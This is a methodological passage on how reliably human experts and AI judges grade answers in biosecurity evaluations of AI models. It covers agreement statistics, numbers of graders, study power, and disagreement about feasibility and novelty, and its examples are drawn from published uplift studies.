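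The graders' expertise is a bigger uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues say that experts wrote the test scenarios, but when describing the grading they give no qualifications for the two graders, whom they call annotators. The result can't count as agreement between biosecurity experts without that information.

Expertise may not have mattered much for this task. For each scenario, the graders checked for five listed critical details and answered set questions, such as whether the response named specific materials or put steps in order. They didn't have to judge whether the information was correct or would work in a laboratory, which Zhu and colleagues say their test doesn't measure. Two graders could therefore agree that an answer contains a complete workflow without either of them knowing that it would fail.

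A clear rule can lead graders to agree on the wrong thing. For example, a 2025 trial by Active Site tested whether AI models helped 153 novices with laboratory work over eight weeks. In one computer-based subtask, participants had to choose the right materials from a list of 17. The original analysis recorded only 4 failures among the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) presents a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. The reanalysis found that many of the "successful" participants had requested several materials, including wrong ones. It instead used laboratory notebooks to check which materials participants used in their last attempt, and the number of failures rose from 4 to 27.

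The two ways of coding agree on 37 of the 60 participants, for a kappa of just 0.16. This disagreement is between two coding rules, not between two graders with different standards. Checking whether a request includes the right materials is easy, so a second person applying the original rule would probably have agreed with the first almost every time. Their agreement would not have shown that the rule was measuring the wrong thing.

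The change affected the trial's interpretation. Only 12 people in the AI group completed the whole task. Under the original coding, they were 21% of the 56 who had chosen correctly, which made a lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle. Rodriguez and colleagues also excluded four people who chose the right materials but used the wrong method. This left 29 people who could have succeeded in the laboratory, of whom 12 (41%) did. Bad advice from the AI models therefore explains more of the failures than it appeared to under the original coding.

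### When a second expert confirms the first

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one of the first large uplift studies. Fifty biology experts and 50 students each attempted five tasks. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

An expert from Gryphon Scientific with a doctorate in virology and more than ten years' experience scored the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation, each from 1 to 10. A second outside expert then confirmed the scores, and an automated grader checked them again. The human graders didn't know which participants had used GPT-4.

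A grader who confirms an existing score decides whether it is defensible, rather than choosing a score independently. On a 10-point scale, a reasonable person might defend a 6, a 7 or an 8 for the same answer, so three checks are not equivalent to three independent opinions.

In this invented example, the second expert changes a score only if it is more than two points from their own:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
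|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 8 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Second expert, scoring alone | 6 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Score after confirmation | 8 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 6 |

The second expert confirms nine of the ten scores, but would have independently given the same score to only one answer. Suppose the threshold for concern is 8. The first expert would put answers 1, 4 and 8 over the threshold, while the second would put only answer 6 over it. After confirmation, answers 1 and 8 are over the threshold, although the second expert would not have scored either that high independently.

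This example makes confirmation look more informative than it probably is, because it assumes that the first score doesn't influence the second expert's opinion. In practice, an expert who sees a score of 8 would probably be more inclined to think the answer deserves an 8. Confirmation is still useful for catching slips, such as a step that the first expert overlooked. But the number of confirmed scores doesn't measure inter-rater reliability. To measure it, the second expert would have to score at least some of the answers before seeing the first expert's scores.

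The lack of an independent second score affects some of OpenAI's results more than others. Experts with access to GPT-4 scored an average of 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher than students without it, but neither difference was statistically significant. The same expert grader scored all the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, so a strict or generous grader would have shifted the averages with and without GPT-4 by a similar amount and could have left the difference between them largely unchanged.

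However, the blinding may have been incomplete. Participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers with more relevant details, so a grader might have guessed who had used it.

OpenAI also counted how many people in each group scored at least 8 for accuracy, which it treated as a threshold for increased concern. Those counts depend on how strict the grader was, because a grader who was one point stricter would have put everyone who scored exactly 8 below the threshold.

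The scoring rules could also magnify a disagreement. A participant who missed an early step received no accuracy points for the later steps in that part of the task. Two experts who disagreed only about whether a participant had covered one early step could therefore give scores several points apart.

### One expert, or an average of several

The Beam trial and OpenAI's check on the automated grader for the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* each had only one expert, so neither can measure agreement between experts.

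RAND used more experts for its BioTAQ test, which asks AI models about laboratory techniques. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. They reported, as a preliminary finding, that their automated grader was on a par with human experts, and said that a more rigorous study was needed.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, used the same test to compare ways of automating the grading. Three biologists with doctorates had scored 48 answers from an older AI model. Each question had its own list of 1 to 22 criteria, and the biologists had no training session before they started. Dev and colleagues averaged the three scores for each answer and treated the average as the correct one. (For another test in the same report, only one biologist graded each attempt.)

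Averaging experts' scores usually produces a more reliable score, but it hides disagreement. Scores of 2, 5 and 8 have the same average as three scores of 5, but their spread suggests that the rubric is unclear or that the experts have different standards. An evaluator should publish a measure of agreement alongside the average, or release the individual scores.

The automated grader's errors are hard to interpret without a measure of how closely the experts agreed with each other. The best version of the grader missed the experts' average by 12% of the scale. This could mean that it still makes many mistakes, or that it is already as close to the average as a fourth biologist would be.

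Some of that error may come from disagreement between the experts. Suppose a question has a single yes-or-no criterion, and two experts say yes while the third says no. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0, the average is 0.67. A program that gives the majority answer scores the criterion 1 and appears to be wrong by a third of the scale. No yes-or-no grade could match the average, so even a perfect grader would have an error above zero.

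Dev and colleagues also asked three research assistants, who had taken no more than introductory biology at university, to grade the 48 answers. The assistants' scores differed from the experts' average by only 19% of the scale. The automated grader's advantage over them was 5.3 percentage points in a simple comparison. Adjusting for differences between individual graders reduced it to 1.5 points, and it was no longer statistically significant.

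The assistants' performance suggests that a detailed list of criteria can replace some expert knowledge. If the three biologists' scores were not much closer to one another than the assistants' scores were to the biologists' average, paying for experts may have added little on this test.

Comparing averages across a whole test hides even more disagreement. *LabCompiler* (2026) describes a framework for carrying out laboratory protocols that contain gaps or errors. Two experts, each with three to five years of relevant experience, independently rated 30% of the answers to a protocol-repair task. Across the tasks that experts checked, their overall scores differed from an AI judge's by −1.6 to +1.8 percentage points.

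This is good evidence that the AI judge was about as strict as the experts overall, but not that they agreed about individual answers. If the experts passed one half of the answers and the judge passed the other half, both would have a pass rate of 50% and they would disagree about every answer.

### How many graders each study used

The table compares the biosecurity studies and two closely related laboratory tests. Its last column gives each study's evidence about agreement between people.

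| Study | Graders per answer | What they scored | Independent scoring | Evidence of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FUSE* | 3 safety experts | 50 conversations and 50 answers | Yes, with the model's name and AI judge's score hidden | ICC 0.91 and 0.85; alpha 0.80 and 0.82; verdict kappa 0.71 and 0.68 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 graders of unstated expertise | 250 responses | Yes, with the program's label hidden | Kappa 0.93 |
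| *LabCompiler* | 2 experts with 3–5 years' experience | 30% of protocol-repair answers | Yes | Experts' overall scores compared only with an AI judge's |
| Dev and colleagues (BioTAQ) | 3 biologists with doctorates | 48 answers | Not stated | Experts' scores averaged |
| OpenAI (2024) | 1 expert, then 1 to confirm | Five tasks for each of 100 people | No, but the use of GPT-4 was hidden | Confirmation only |
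| *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* | 1 expert | Check on an automated grader | Only one expert | None possible |
| Beam trial | 1 expert | Every plan | Only one expert | None possible |

The number of graders is a poor guide to how much a study reveals about agreement. BioTAQ had as many experts per answer as FUSE, but FUSE reveals far more because its researchers compared the experts' scores before averaging them, a step that required no additional grading.

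More graders can still help. The CBRN threshold study included both technical and operational experts, so it could in principle separate disagreement within a profession from disagreement between professions, which a panel of three similar experts can't do.

No study in the table reports an agreement coefficient for several confirmed biosecurity specialists who independently scored long biological plans. FUSE comes closest, but its experts scored conversations and answers about both chemistry and biology.

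### What medical studies suggest

Medical studies in which trained people judge long AI answers offer a useful comparison. They suggest that graders agree more about what an answer says than about whether it is right.

*Curbside Chatbots* (2026) examines the treatments that AI models recommend for mental-health problems. Two coders read each of 200 responses and recorded the AI's position on nearly 3,000 treatments. Alpha was 0.84 for whether the AI had advised against a treatment, but 0.61 for which of four positions it had taken (recommended, neutral, mixed or advised against).

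In an earlier round with different responses, nearly all the disagreement was about whether the AI had recommended a treatment or mentioned it neutrally. The yes-or-no question avoids this by putting both in the same category.

A biosecurity evaluator can't always merge categories, because merging helps only if the decision doesn't depend on the boundary between them. In BioDisclose, the most difficult boundary was between general concepts and specific details, which was also the threshold for the study's main result. If Zhu and colleagues had merged the two, they would have lost the distinction they most wanted to measure.

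Experts can agree only moderately on a yes-or-no question if it requires expert judgement. When physicians in Philipp and colleagues' German study judged whether AI answers were correct, their kappas were 0.62 and 0.66. Agreement was well above that, at 0.84, in the study that coded whether an AI had advised against a treatment. The two studies used different coefficients and different answers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Its direction makes sense because a coder can find advice against a treatment in the text, while a physician has to compare an answer with medical knowledge that may be incomplete or disputed.

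Experts can disagree even on multiple-choice questions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), three experts who answered such questions about cancer research papers had an alpha of only 0.34.

Agreement can also vary widely within one study. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts rated 330 short patient histories written by AI. They agreed almost perfectly on items about diagnosis and how the histories were constructed, but less on the cognitive formulation, a clinician's explanation of the thoughts and behaviour behind a patient's problem.

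That agreement varied with how the AI had produced the histories. The experts' agreement on these items ranged from 0.82 to 0.95 when the AI worked from a full formulation, but fell to 0.43 on one item and 0.54 on another when it had no formulation. With the simplest prompt, agreement was 0.36 on one item. These figures are versions of Gwet's AC1, which often gives high values, so 0.36 is especially low. The experts may have found it easier to agree when the explanation was clearly present than when they had to infer it from scattered hints.

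Specialists scoring biosecurity plans might show the same pattern, agreeing about a plan that explains every decision but disagreeing about one that doesn't give its reasoning. A single coefficient for a mixed set of plans would hide this difference, so it is worth calculating agreement separately for complete and incomplete plans if there are enough of each.

Three AI judges rated the same patient histories, and their agreement was typically above 0.93 regardless of how the AI had produced the histories. But with the simplest prompt, agreement among all five raters fell to 0.10 on one item, mainly because the AI judges and the clinicians gave different ratings. An evaluator who had used only the AI judges would have missed this difference.

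## How many graders and shared answers a study needs

Before deciding how many graders to hire, an evaluator has to decide which grader scores which answers. Suppose three experts have to score 150 plans between them. They could divide the work in three ways:

| Design | Who scores what | Scores per expert | Total scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | All three experts score all 150 plans | 150 | 450 |
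| Shared subset | All three score the same 30 plans, and each scores 40 of the others alone | 70 | 210 |
| One grader per answer | Each expert scores 50 plans alone | 50 | 150 |

The crossed design gives the most information because it shows which experts are strict and where they disagree, and it averages three scores for every plan. A shared subset gives much of the same information for less than half the work, though most plans are still scored by only one expert. With one grader per plan, a study can't measure agreement. If one expert's scores are low, that expert may be strict or may have received the worst plans.

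RAND's TwistDNA tests AI agents on a computer-based biology task. Seven AI models made ten attempts each, and one of three biologists with doctorates scored each of the 70 logs from 0 to 6. Dev and colleagues treated these scores as correct when they tested automated graders, although no log had a second score.

The best automated grader differed from the biologists by only about 0.2 points on average, which is indirect evidence of how well the biologists agreed with each other. A program that applied one standard could hardly have matched all three so closely if their strictness had differed by several points. But the close match could also mean that most logs were easy to score. If all three biologists had scored 20 of the 70 logs, the 40 extra scores would have given a first direct estimate of agreement.

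Graders can also overlap in rotating pairs. *How to Estimate Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Interrater Reliability* (ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, 2025) describes a pilot with 60 videos and six raters. Each rater scores 20 videos and each video gets two scores, for 120 scores instead of the 360 in a crossed design. The pairs have to rotate because if Grader A always works with B, and C with D, you can't tell from the scores whether A is stricter than C.

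Standard ICC software is designed for data in which every grader has scored every answer. Ten Hove and colleagues used simulated data to compare three methods for handling incomplete scores, and they recommend fitting a random-effects model by maximum likelihood. They provide free R code for this.

### How many answers to share

An estimate of reliability from a few shared answers is very imprecise. For a consistency ICC of r, with k graders and n shared answers, a standard approximation for the 95% margin of error is:

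margin = 1.96 × (1 − r) × (1 + (k − 1) × r) × √(2 / (k × (k − 1) × (n − 1)))

The table shows the margin when the true ICC is 0.7.

| Shared answers | Two graders | Three graders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.33 | ±0.27 |
| 30 | ±0.19 | ±0.15 |
| 50 | ±0.14 | ±0.12 |
| 100 | ±0.10 | ±0.08 |

With ten answers and two graders, the reliability estimate could easily be 0.4 or almost 1. Thirty shared answers is a reasonable minimum and matches Koo and Li's advice. Fifty or more would be better if an important decision depends on the result.

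Shared answers also show how much graders differ in strictness. If the differences between two graders' scores have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, as in the earlier example of ten plans, the evaluator can estimate the gap in strictness to within about 4 points from ten shared answers and about 2.3 points from 30. The evaluator should pick the shared answers at random and mix them in with the rest, so that graders don't take special care over them.

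### What another grader adds

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, predicts how much reliability improves when an evaluator averages several graders' scores.

Suppose one grader's scores have a total variance of 1 and a reliability of r. Real differences between answers then account for r of the variance, and the unwanted variance is 1 − r. As in the average-grader ICC, averaging k graders divides only the unwanted variance by k:

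reliability of the average = r / (r + (1 − r) / k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

| Reliability of one grader | Two graders | Three | Five | Ten | Graders needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 2 |

Adding a second grader usually improves reliability more than adding any later one. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports the same pattern for human raters scoring writing tests. Their reliability rose most between one rater and two, and reached 0.81 with two raters and two writing tasks.

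The formula works only if the extra graders are about as good as the first and make independent errors. Ellis (2012) adds in *A standard for test reliability in group research* that it must at least be possible to have more graders of the same kind. If a child's parents are the raters, there is no point in calculating how reliable ten parents' ratings would be. The same applies when only two or three people are qualified to judge a plan.

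Mistakes that every grader makes are a bigger problem, because the formula counts them as real differences between answers and so predicts a reliability that is too high.

### What unreliable scores cost an uplift study

Suppose access to an AI model improves people's plans by 5 points on average, and true plan quality within each group has a standard deviation of 10 points. The true difference between the groups is then 0.5 standard deviations.

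If the scores have a reliability of 0.5, the unwanted variance is as large as the true variance, at 100 each. The standard deviation of the scores rises to √200, or 14.1 points. The average gap is still 5 points, but this is now only 5 / 14.1 = 0.35 standard deviations. In general:

observed difference = true difference × √reliability

*Clarifying the reliability paradox* (Karvelis and Diaconescu, 2025) derives this rule for treatment and control groups, partly to correct published claims that low reliability matters only for comparing individuals.

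A smaller observed difference requires a larger study. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs roughly this many people:

people per group = 2 × (2.8 / observed difference)²

With perfectly reliable scores, a study needs about 64 participants per group. Halving the reliability doubles the number to about 128. At that lower reliability, a study that recruited only 64 per group would have roughly a 50% chance of detecting the difference.

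OpenAI's 2024 trial had 25 people in each group. A trial of that size has about a 41% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations if the scores are perfectly reliable, and about a 23% chance if their reliability is 0.5. A non-significant result from a trial this small is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

A second grader for every plan would raise the reliability from 0.5 to 0.67 and reduce the sample from 128 to 96 people per group. Across both groups, the study would need 64 fewer participants but 128 more gradings, so the second grader saves money if recruiting and testing a participant costs more than two gradings. Ellis gives a formula for the most efficient number:

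best number of graders = √(((1 − r) / r) × (cost per participant / cost per grading))

If r is 0.5, each participant costs $900 before grading, and each grading costs $100, the best number of graders is √9 = 3. Lower reliability and more expensive participants both increase the best number. Participants who spend two days on a plan will often be expensive enough to justify at least a second grader.

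This calculation applies only to group averages. If a decision depends on whether a particular plan would work, recruiting more participants won't make that plan's score more reliable.

### When a strict grader scores more of one group

A larger sample doesn't correct for differences in strictness either. Suppose Grader B scores 10 points lower than Grader A, about the gap between the strict expert in *FUSE* and the other two. Each group in an uplift study has 50 plans:

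| | Plans scored by A | Plans scored by B | Effect of B's strictness on the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI group | 40 | 10 | −2 points |
| Internet group | 25 | 25 | −5 points |

The AI model would appear to add 3 points even if it added nothing. This false effect equals the gap in strictness between the graders (10 points) multiplied by the difference between the strict grader's shares of the two groups (0.5 − 0.2). A split like this could happen by accident, for example if the AI group finished first and only Grader A was free that week. Recruiting more people in the same proportions would make the false effect look more certain.

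Balanced assignment prevents this. If each grader scores 25 plans from each group, Grader B's strictness lowers both averages by 5 points and leaves the difference between them unchanged. Shuffling all 100 plans together and giving each grader half isn't quite enough, because the strict grader would typically, by chance, get a share of one group about 10 percentage points larger than their share of the other, which would shift the difference between the averages by about 1 point. Shuffling each group's plans separately and dividing each pile equally is better. Someone other than the graders should do this, so that the graders don't learn which plans came from people with the AI model.

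Giving each group its own graders is also inefficient. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, planned a comparison of two kinds of heart scan. Eight radiologists who each read both kinds of scan for 134 patients would give the same statistical power as 20 radiologists who each read only one kind for 135 patients. The first design needs 2,144 readings and the second 2,700. In an uplift study, each plan belongs to only one group, but every grader can still score plans from both groups.

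Giving each grader an equal share of answers from both groups doesn't remove every bias. If one grader is unusually impressed by long plans, and people with AI write longer ones, that grader will still favour the AI group. Comparing that grader's scores with several others' would reveal the bias.

### Would other experts have given the same result?

A study's results depend on which answers and graders it happened to include. Published margins of error often account only for the choice of answers.

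*FUSE* reports a 95% interval of 0.85 to 0.95 for its experts' agreement on defence. To calculate it, the researchers repeatedly drew conversations at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ICC for each of the 2,000 draws. They used the same three experts' scores every time, so the interval shows how much the result might change with other conversations, but not with other experts.

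The gaps between the three experts' average defence scores give a rough idea of that second uncertainty. The experts' overall average was 58.7. If they were a random sample of qualified experts, the 95% interval for the average across all such experts would run from about 43 to 75. The interval is wide because three people are too few to show how much experts in general differ, and having the same three score 500 conversations would hardly narrow it.

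Dev and colleagues also resampled only the answers when they calculated margins of error for their automated graders, so the margins can't show how those graders would have compared with a different set of three biologists.

Results can look more certain than they are when the analysis ignores that the same people rate many conversations. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, simulated comparisons between two AI models, one of them deliberately made worse. They used real safety ratings from 123 people who had each rated the same 350 conversations. On one measure with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when the analysis ignored this overlap and 0.045 when it accounted for it.

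In another dataset, separate sets of raters each scored a batch of online comments for toxicity. Accounting for the batches increased the number of ratings needed for a significant result by two to five times. Biosecurity experts with a detailed rubric may disagree less than these raters, so the increase could be smaller for them.

Radiologists have long planned studies for both kinds of uncertainty. In Hillis and Schartz's example, a study with five radiologists needs 126 patients to reach a conclusion about those five, but 213 to reach one about radiologists in general. With three radiologists, even 2,000 patients would not be enough for the general conclusion. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four radiologists, and preferably more. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites this advice and reports a study with 17 radiologists and 500 cases.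 Among the biosecurity studies that state how many people graded each plan or answer, only the CBRN threshold study meets the minimum of four, with four to six gradings per plan.

When a study has fewer than four readers, Hillis and Schartz suggest limiting the conclusion to those readers as a useful first step. This means treating the graders as fixed, which ten Hove and colleagues advise against. Such an analysis can show that three particular experts scored one model's answers higher than another's, but not that qualified experts in general would.

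### Dividing a budget between graders and questions

Generalizability theory helps an evaluator decide whether to pay for more graders or more questions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes it as a way to assess how well a score obtained under one set of conditions would hold under others the researcher considers equally acceptable. The evaluator first uses a pilot to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. A decision study then uses those estimates to predict the reliability of other designs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) notes that with human raters this usually means choosing how many raters, items and occasions a study can afford.

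Suppose the aim is to rank several AI models, and every grader scores every model's answer to every question. In this invented pilot, the scores have four relevant sources of variance:

| Source | What it means | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Some models really are better overall | 4 |
| Model and question | A model does unusually well or badly on some questions | 20 |
| Model and grader | A grader tends to favour one model's answers | 1 |
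| Remainder | Individual readings of particular answers, and chance | 30 |

The unwanted variance in each model's average score is:

error = 20 / questions + 1 / graders + 30 / (questions × graders)

Reliability is 4 / (4 + error). If the evaluator can afford 120 gradings for each model, the options include:

| Graders | Questions | Error | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 1.42 | 0.74 |
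| 2 | 60 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.08 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 20 | 1.42 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 10 | 2.33 | 0.63 |

Two or three graders are best here. Twelve would leave too few questions, and with only one, that grader's preference for a model would affect the scores on every question. Even with unlimited questions, a study with one grader could not exceed a reliability of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

This calculation leaves out grader strictness, which doesn't affect the ranking here. An evaluator comparing scores with a fixed threshold should add the variance in strictness, divided by the number of graders, to the error variance.

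Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured the same limit with AI judges. On one popular set of chat questions, two judges reached a reliability of 0.75 by scoring 30 questions, while one judge needed 77. A single judge could not have reached 0.8 with any number of questions. Human experts may have stronger or weaker preferences than AI judges, but the same formula applies to both.

Improving the scoring instructions was a far cheaper way to reduce the number of judges needed. The number needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3 when the benchmark's own instructions, a 1–10 scale and reference answers replaced a generic rubric. A biosecurity evaluator should therefore consider improving the rubric before recruiting more experts.

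The main weakness of a decision study is that it relies on the pilot's estimates. A pilot with three graders gives little information about how much graders vary, so predictions based on it are rough. They are still useful for ruling out clearly wasteful designs, such as the one in the last row of the table.

### Why panels are small, and when a few experts are enough

Few people know enough to judge a complex biological plan, and their time is expensive. The research assistants who graded RAND's 48 BioTAQ answers took about four hours, or five minutes per answer. At that pace, three experts scoring 150 answers each would need more than 37 hours in total, and long plans would take much longer.

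Security further limits the pool of graders. Answers and rubrics can be information hazards, meaning they could help someone cause harm. Dev and colleagues withheld the BioTAQ and TwistDNA rubrics for this reason, and *FUSE* restricts its full answers to vetted people. Each additional grader has to be vetted and is one more person who has read the most sensitive answers.

A small panel can be reliable if its members are good at the task. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of ten graders who each have a reliability of 0.3 has a reliability of 0.81. A single FUSE expert had a higher reliability, 0.85, on harm scores, and the average of all three FUSE experts would reach about 0.95.

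Adding a less qualified grader can make the average score worse than the expert's score alone. Suppose an expert's scores have an unwanted variance of 1, and a less experienced grader's have an unwanted variance of x. If their errors are independent, the unwanted variance in their simple average is (1 + x) / 4, which is greater than 1 whenever x is more than 3.

Three well-matched experts may therefore be enough to compare two groups of plans, if they score plans from both groups and agree closely on a reasonable number of shared answers. They are less likely to be enough when a decision depends on a fixed threshold, because all three may be stricter or more generous than other experts. Agreement among the three can't show whether they are, however many plans they score.

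## Why experts disagree about feasibility, novelty and severity

A panel's total scores can be highly reliable even when its graders disagree about the part of an answer that matters most, because the total adds up several criteria. Graders may agree about whether a plan is complete but disagree about whether it would work. To fix this, an evaluator has to know which criteria the graders disagree on and why.

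### Do judgements cause more disagreement than facts?

Medical studies of AI answers suggest, as one would expect, that experts agree about facts and disagree about judgements. Researchers seldom test this directly, because few want to pay several experts to answer a question that looks factual.

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* had seven specialists in cancer, infectious disease and related fields appraise 24 papers on whether a particular virus contributes to breast cancer. Three of the seven read each paper, but they answered only the questions that needed specialist knowledge. A single trainee answered the questions the researchers considered objective, so the study can't show whether experts agree more about facts than about judgements.

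The study shows which judgements divided the experts. All three chose different options in 26 of 336 multiple-choice cases (7.7%) and gave different ratings in 19 of 96 rating-scale cases (19.8%). These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the chance of a three-way split depends on the number of options. Three people can't all differ on a yes-or-no question, but if they answered at random, they would all differ 38% of the time with four options and 48% of the time on a five-point scale. One of the study's four rating scales ran from 0 to 10 and summed each expert's verdicts on a series of criteria, so small disagreements could add up.

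Breaking the figures down by question is more informative:

| What the experts judged | Format | Cases in which all three differed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sample was large enough | Multiple choice | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Whether the findings applied to African populations | Multiple choice | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Five of the criteria for whether a microbe causes cancer | Multiple choice | 15 of 120 (13%) |
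| The other seven multiple-choice questions | Multiple choice | 0 of 168 |
| Reliability of the paper | Five-point scale | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Strength of evidence, and effect on the case against the virus | Five-point scale | 7 of 48 (15%) |
| Sum of the verdicts on the criteria | 0–10 | 7 of 24 (29%) |

Half of the multiple-choice questions never drew three different answers from the experts. But the experts disagreed on sample size and applicability roughly as often as they did on the five-point scales. What a question asked seems to have mattered at least as much as its format.

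The experts reached opposite conclusions in only 4 of the 336 cases, with one saying that a paper supported a criterion and another that it refuted it. They could mark each criterion as supported, refuted, uncertain or not examined. So in at least 11 of the 15 three-way splits over the criteria, one expert must have thought that the paper didn't examine the criterion, another that it left the matter uncertain, and the third that it gave an answer. In these splits, the experts seem to have disagreed more about what counts as examining a criterion than about cancer.

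The experts disagreed more on a confusing question than on any of the difficult judgements. The question asked them to tick every reason that applied to a verdict. Based on the study's totals, no two experts chose the same set of reasons in 37 of 56 cases. Some ticked "appropriate methodology" where others ticked "inappropriate methodology". The researchers concluded that the format had confused people and dropped these questions from their analysis.

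*FUSE* is one of the few biosecurity studies to report agreement on separate criteria. Its harm score adds up ratings for completeness, how easily someone could carry out the instructions, how accessible the resources are, and innovation. The experts agreed least on innovation, where the ICC for the average of the three experts was 0.71, compared with 0.77 to 0.94 for the other criteria. Using the Spearman–Brown formula, the ICC for a single expert is about 0.45 for innovation and 0.53 to 0.83 for the others, so agreement on innovation was only slightly lower than on the next-lowest criterion.

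FUSE also had five other AI models re-score some of the material. Their rankings correlated with the main AI judge's at 0.64 to 0.85 on whether a model had resisted dangerous requests, but at only 0.42 to 0.58 on how harmful an answer was. FUSE attributes the difference to judgments about whether instructions are usable being more subjective. That is plausible, but FUSE picked equal numbers of safe, borderline and unsafe conversations for the first comparison, which tends to raise correlations. Agreement among the human experts differed much less between the two tasks.

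The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the premise. Experts disagree far more about some judgements than others, and an evaluator can't predict which ones from whether a question sounds factual.

### Feasibility depends on who carries out the plan

No written plan contains everything a person needs to know, so the grader has to decide whether the person following it could fill the gaps. The two graders of the yeast answer disagreed about workability because they judged this differently.

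When a plan leaves out a detail, graders also can't tell whether the writer knew it. In its 2024 uplift study, OpenAI scored completeness by whether participants had included all the tacit knowledge needed for the key steps, meaning know-how that is hard to write down or teach. Participants with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but OpenAI warned that people searching the internet don't always record a detail they have found, even when they think it important. A strict grader might treat the missing detail as ignorance, while a lenient one might assume that any competent person would fill it in.

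Specialists disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters in the first place. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn:

| Skill | Time to learn, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Following a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
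| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document describes | Years |

They accept that the need for expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but think critics exaggerate how hard the basic skills are to acquire. Their evidence includes the roughly 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a synthetic biology competition each year. This shows that many people can learn laboratory skills with teachers and equipment, but it is weaker evidence about someone working alone. Either side could cite the Active Site trial, in which 12 of the 29 AI-assisted novices with workable materials and methods succeeded.

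A grader who agrees with Jia and colleagues won't mark a plan down for omitting routine technique, but one who agrees with their critics will. Even if both understand the plan perfectly, their scores differ because they hold different views about the people who would carry it out. A rubric whose only question is "how feasible is this plan?" mixes those views into the score.

A harmless example shows how much of this an evaluator can remove. Suppose an AI model writes a plan for finding out whether orange juice loses vitamin C in storage:

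"Stir a little starch into a glass of fresh juice. Add iodine solution drop by drop until a dark blue colour stays, and count the drops. Repeat with juice that is a week old. Fewer drops mean less vitamin C."

The chemistry is sound. Vitamin C uses up the iodine, so the blue colour lasts only once the vitamin C has run out. But the plan doesn't say how much juice to use, how strong the iodine should be or how often to repeat the test. Three graders score the plan's feasibility out of 10, first without knowing who will carry it out, and then for each of two people the evaluator describes.

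| | Who the grader first imagined | Nobody specified | Beginner in a kitchen | Technician in a chemistry laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | A technician | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Grader B | A student with a teacher | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| Grader C | A beginner | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Average | | 6.3 | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Highest minus lowest | | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Describing the person removes four of the six points of disagreement. The other two remain because Grader C thinks the juice's orange colour will make it hard to see when the blue appears, while Graders A and B expect no trouble. This disagreement is factual, and anyone with some juice and iodine could settle it in ten minutes.

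The original average of 6.3 doesn't describe either person's chances, and it is much too high if the evaluator cares about beginners. A specification should cover the person's training, equipment, helpers, time and budget, and whether they can ask an AI model for help when something goes wrong. An evaluator who is unsure which person matters most can ask for two scores, as in the table, instead of leaving each grader to pick one silently.

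This means that whoever designs the evaluation, rather than the graders, chooses the person. The choice is just as debatable, but other people can see it and object.

Specifying the wrong person can be as harmful as not specifying one. Anthropic's feasibility scale refers to a motivated expert, but Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with only basic training. A plan could get full marks on the scale and still be useless to people with basic training.

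FUSE assumes an adversary with general scientific literacy but no specialist expertise or laboratory. A grader who took the lack of a laboratory literally might give almost every answer a low score for practicality, because someone without a laboratory can't do laboratory work. Another might assume that the adversary would find one. These different readings could explain some of the disagreement about practicality.

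### Novelty depends on what the grader has read

A grader can judge feasibility partly from the plan itself, but judging novelty requires comparing the plan with earlier work. No grader has read all of it, and each has read a different part, so they may disagree about whether a plan is new.

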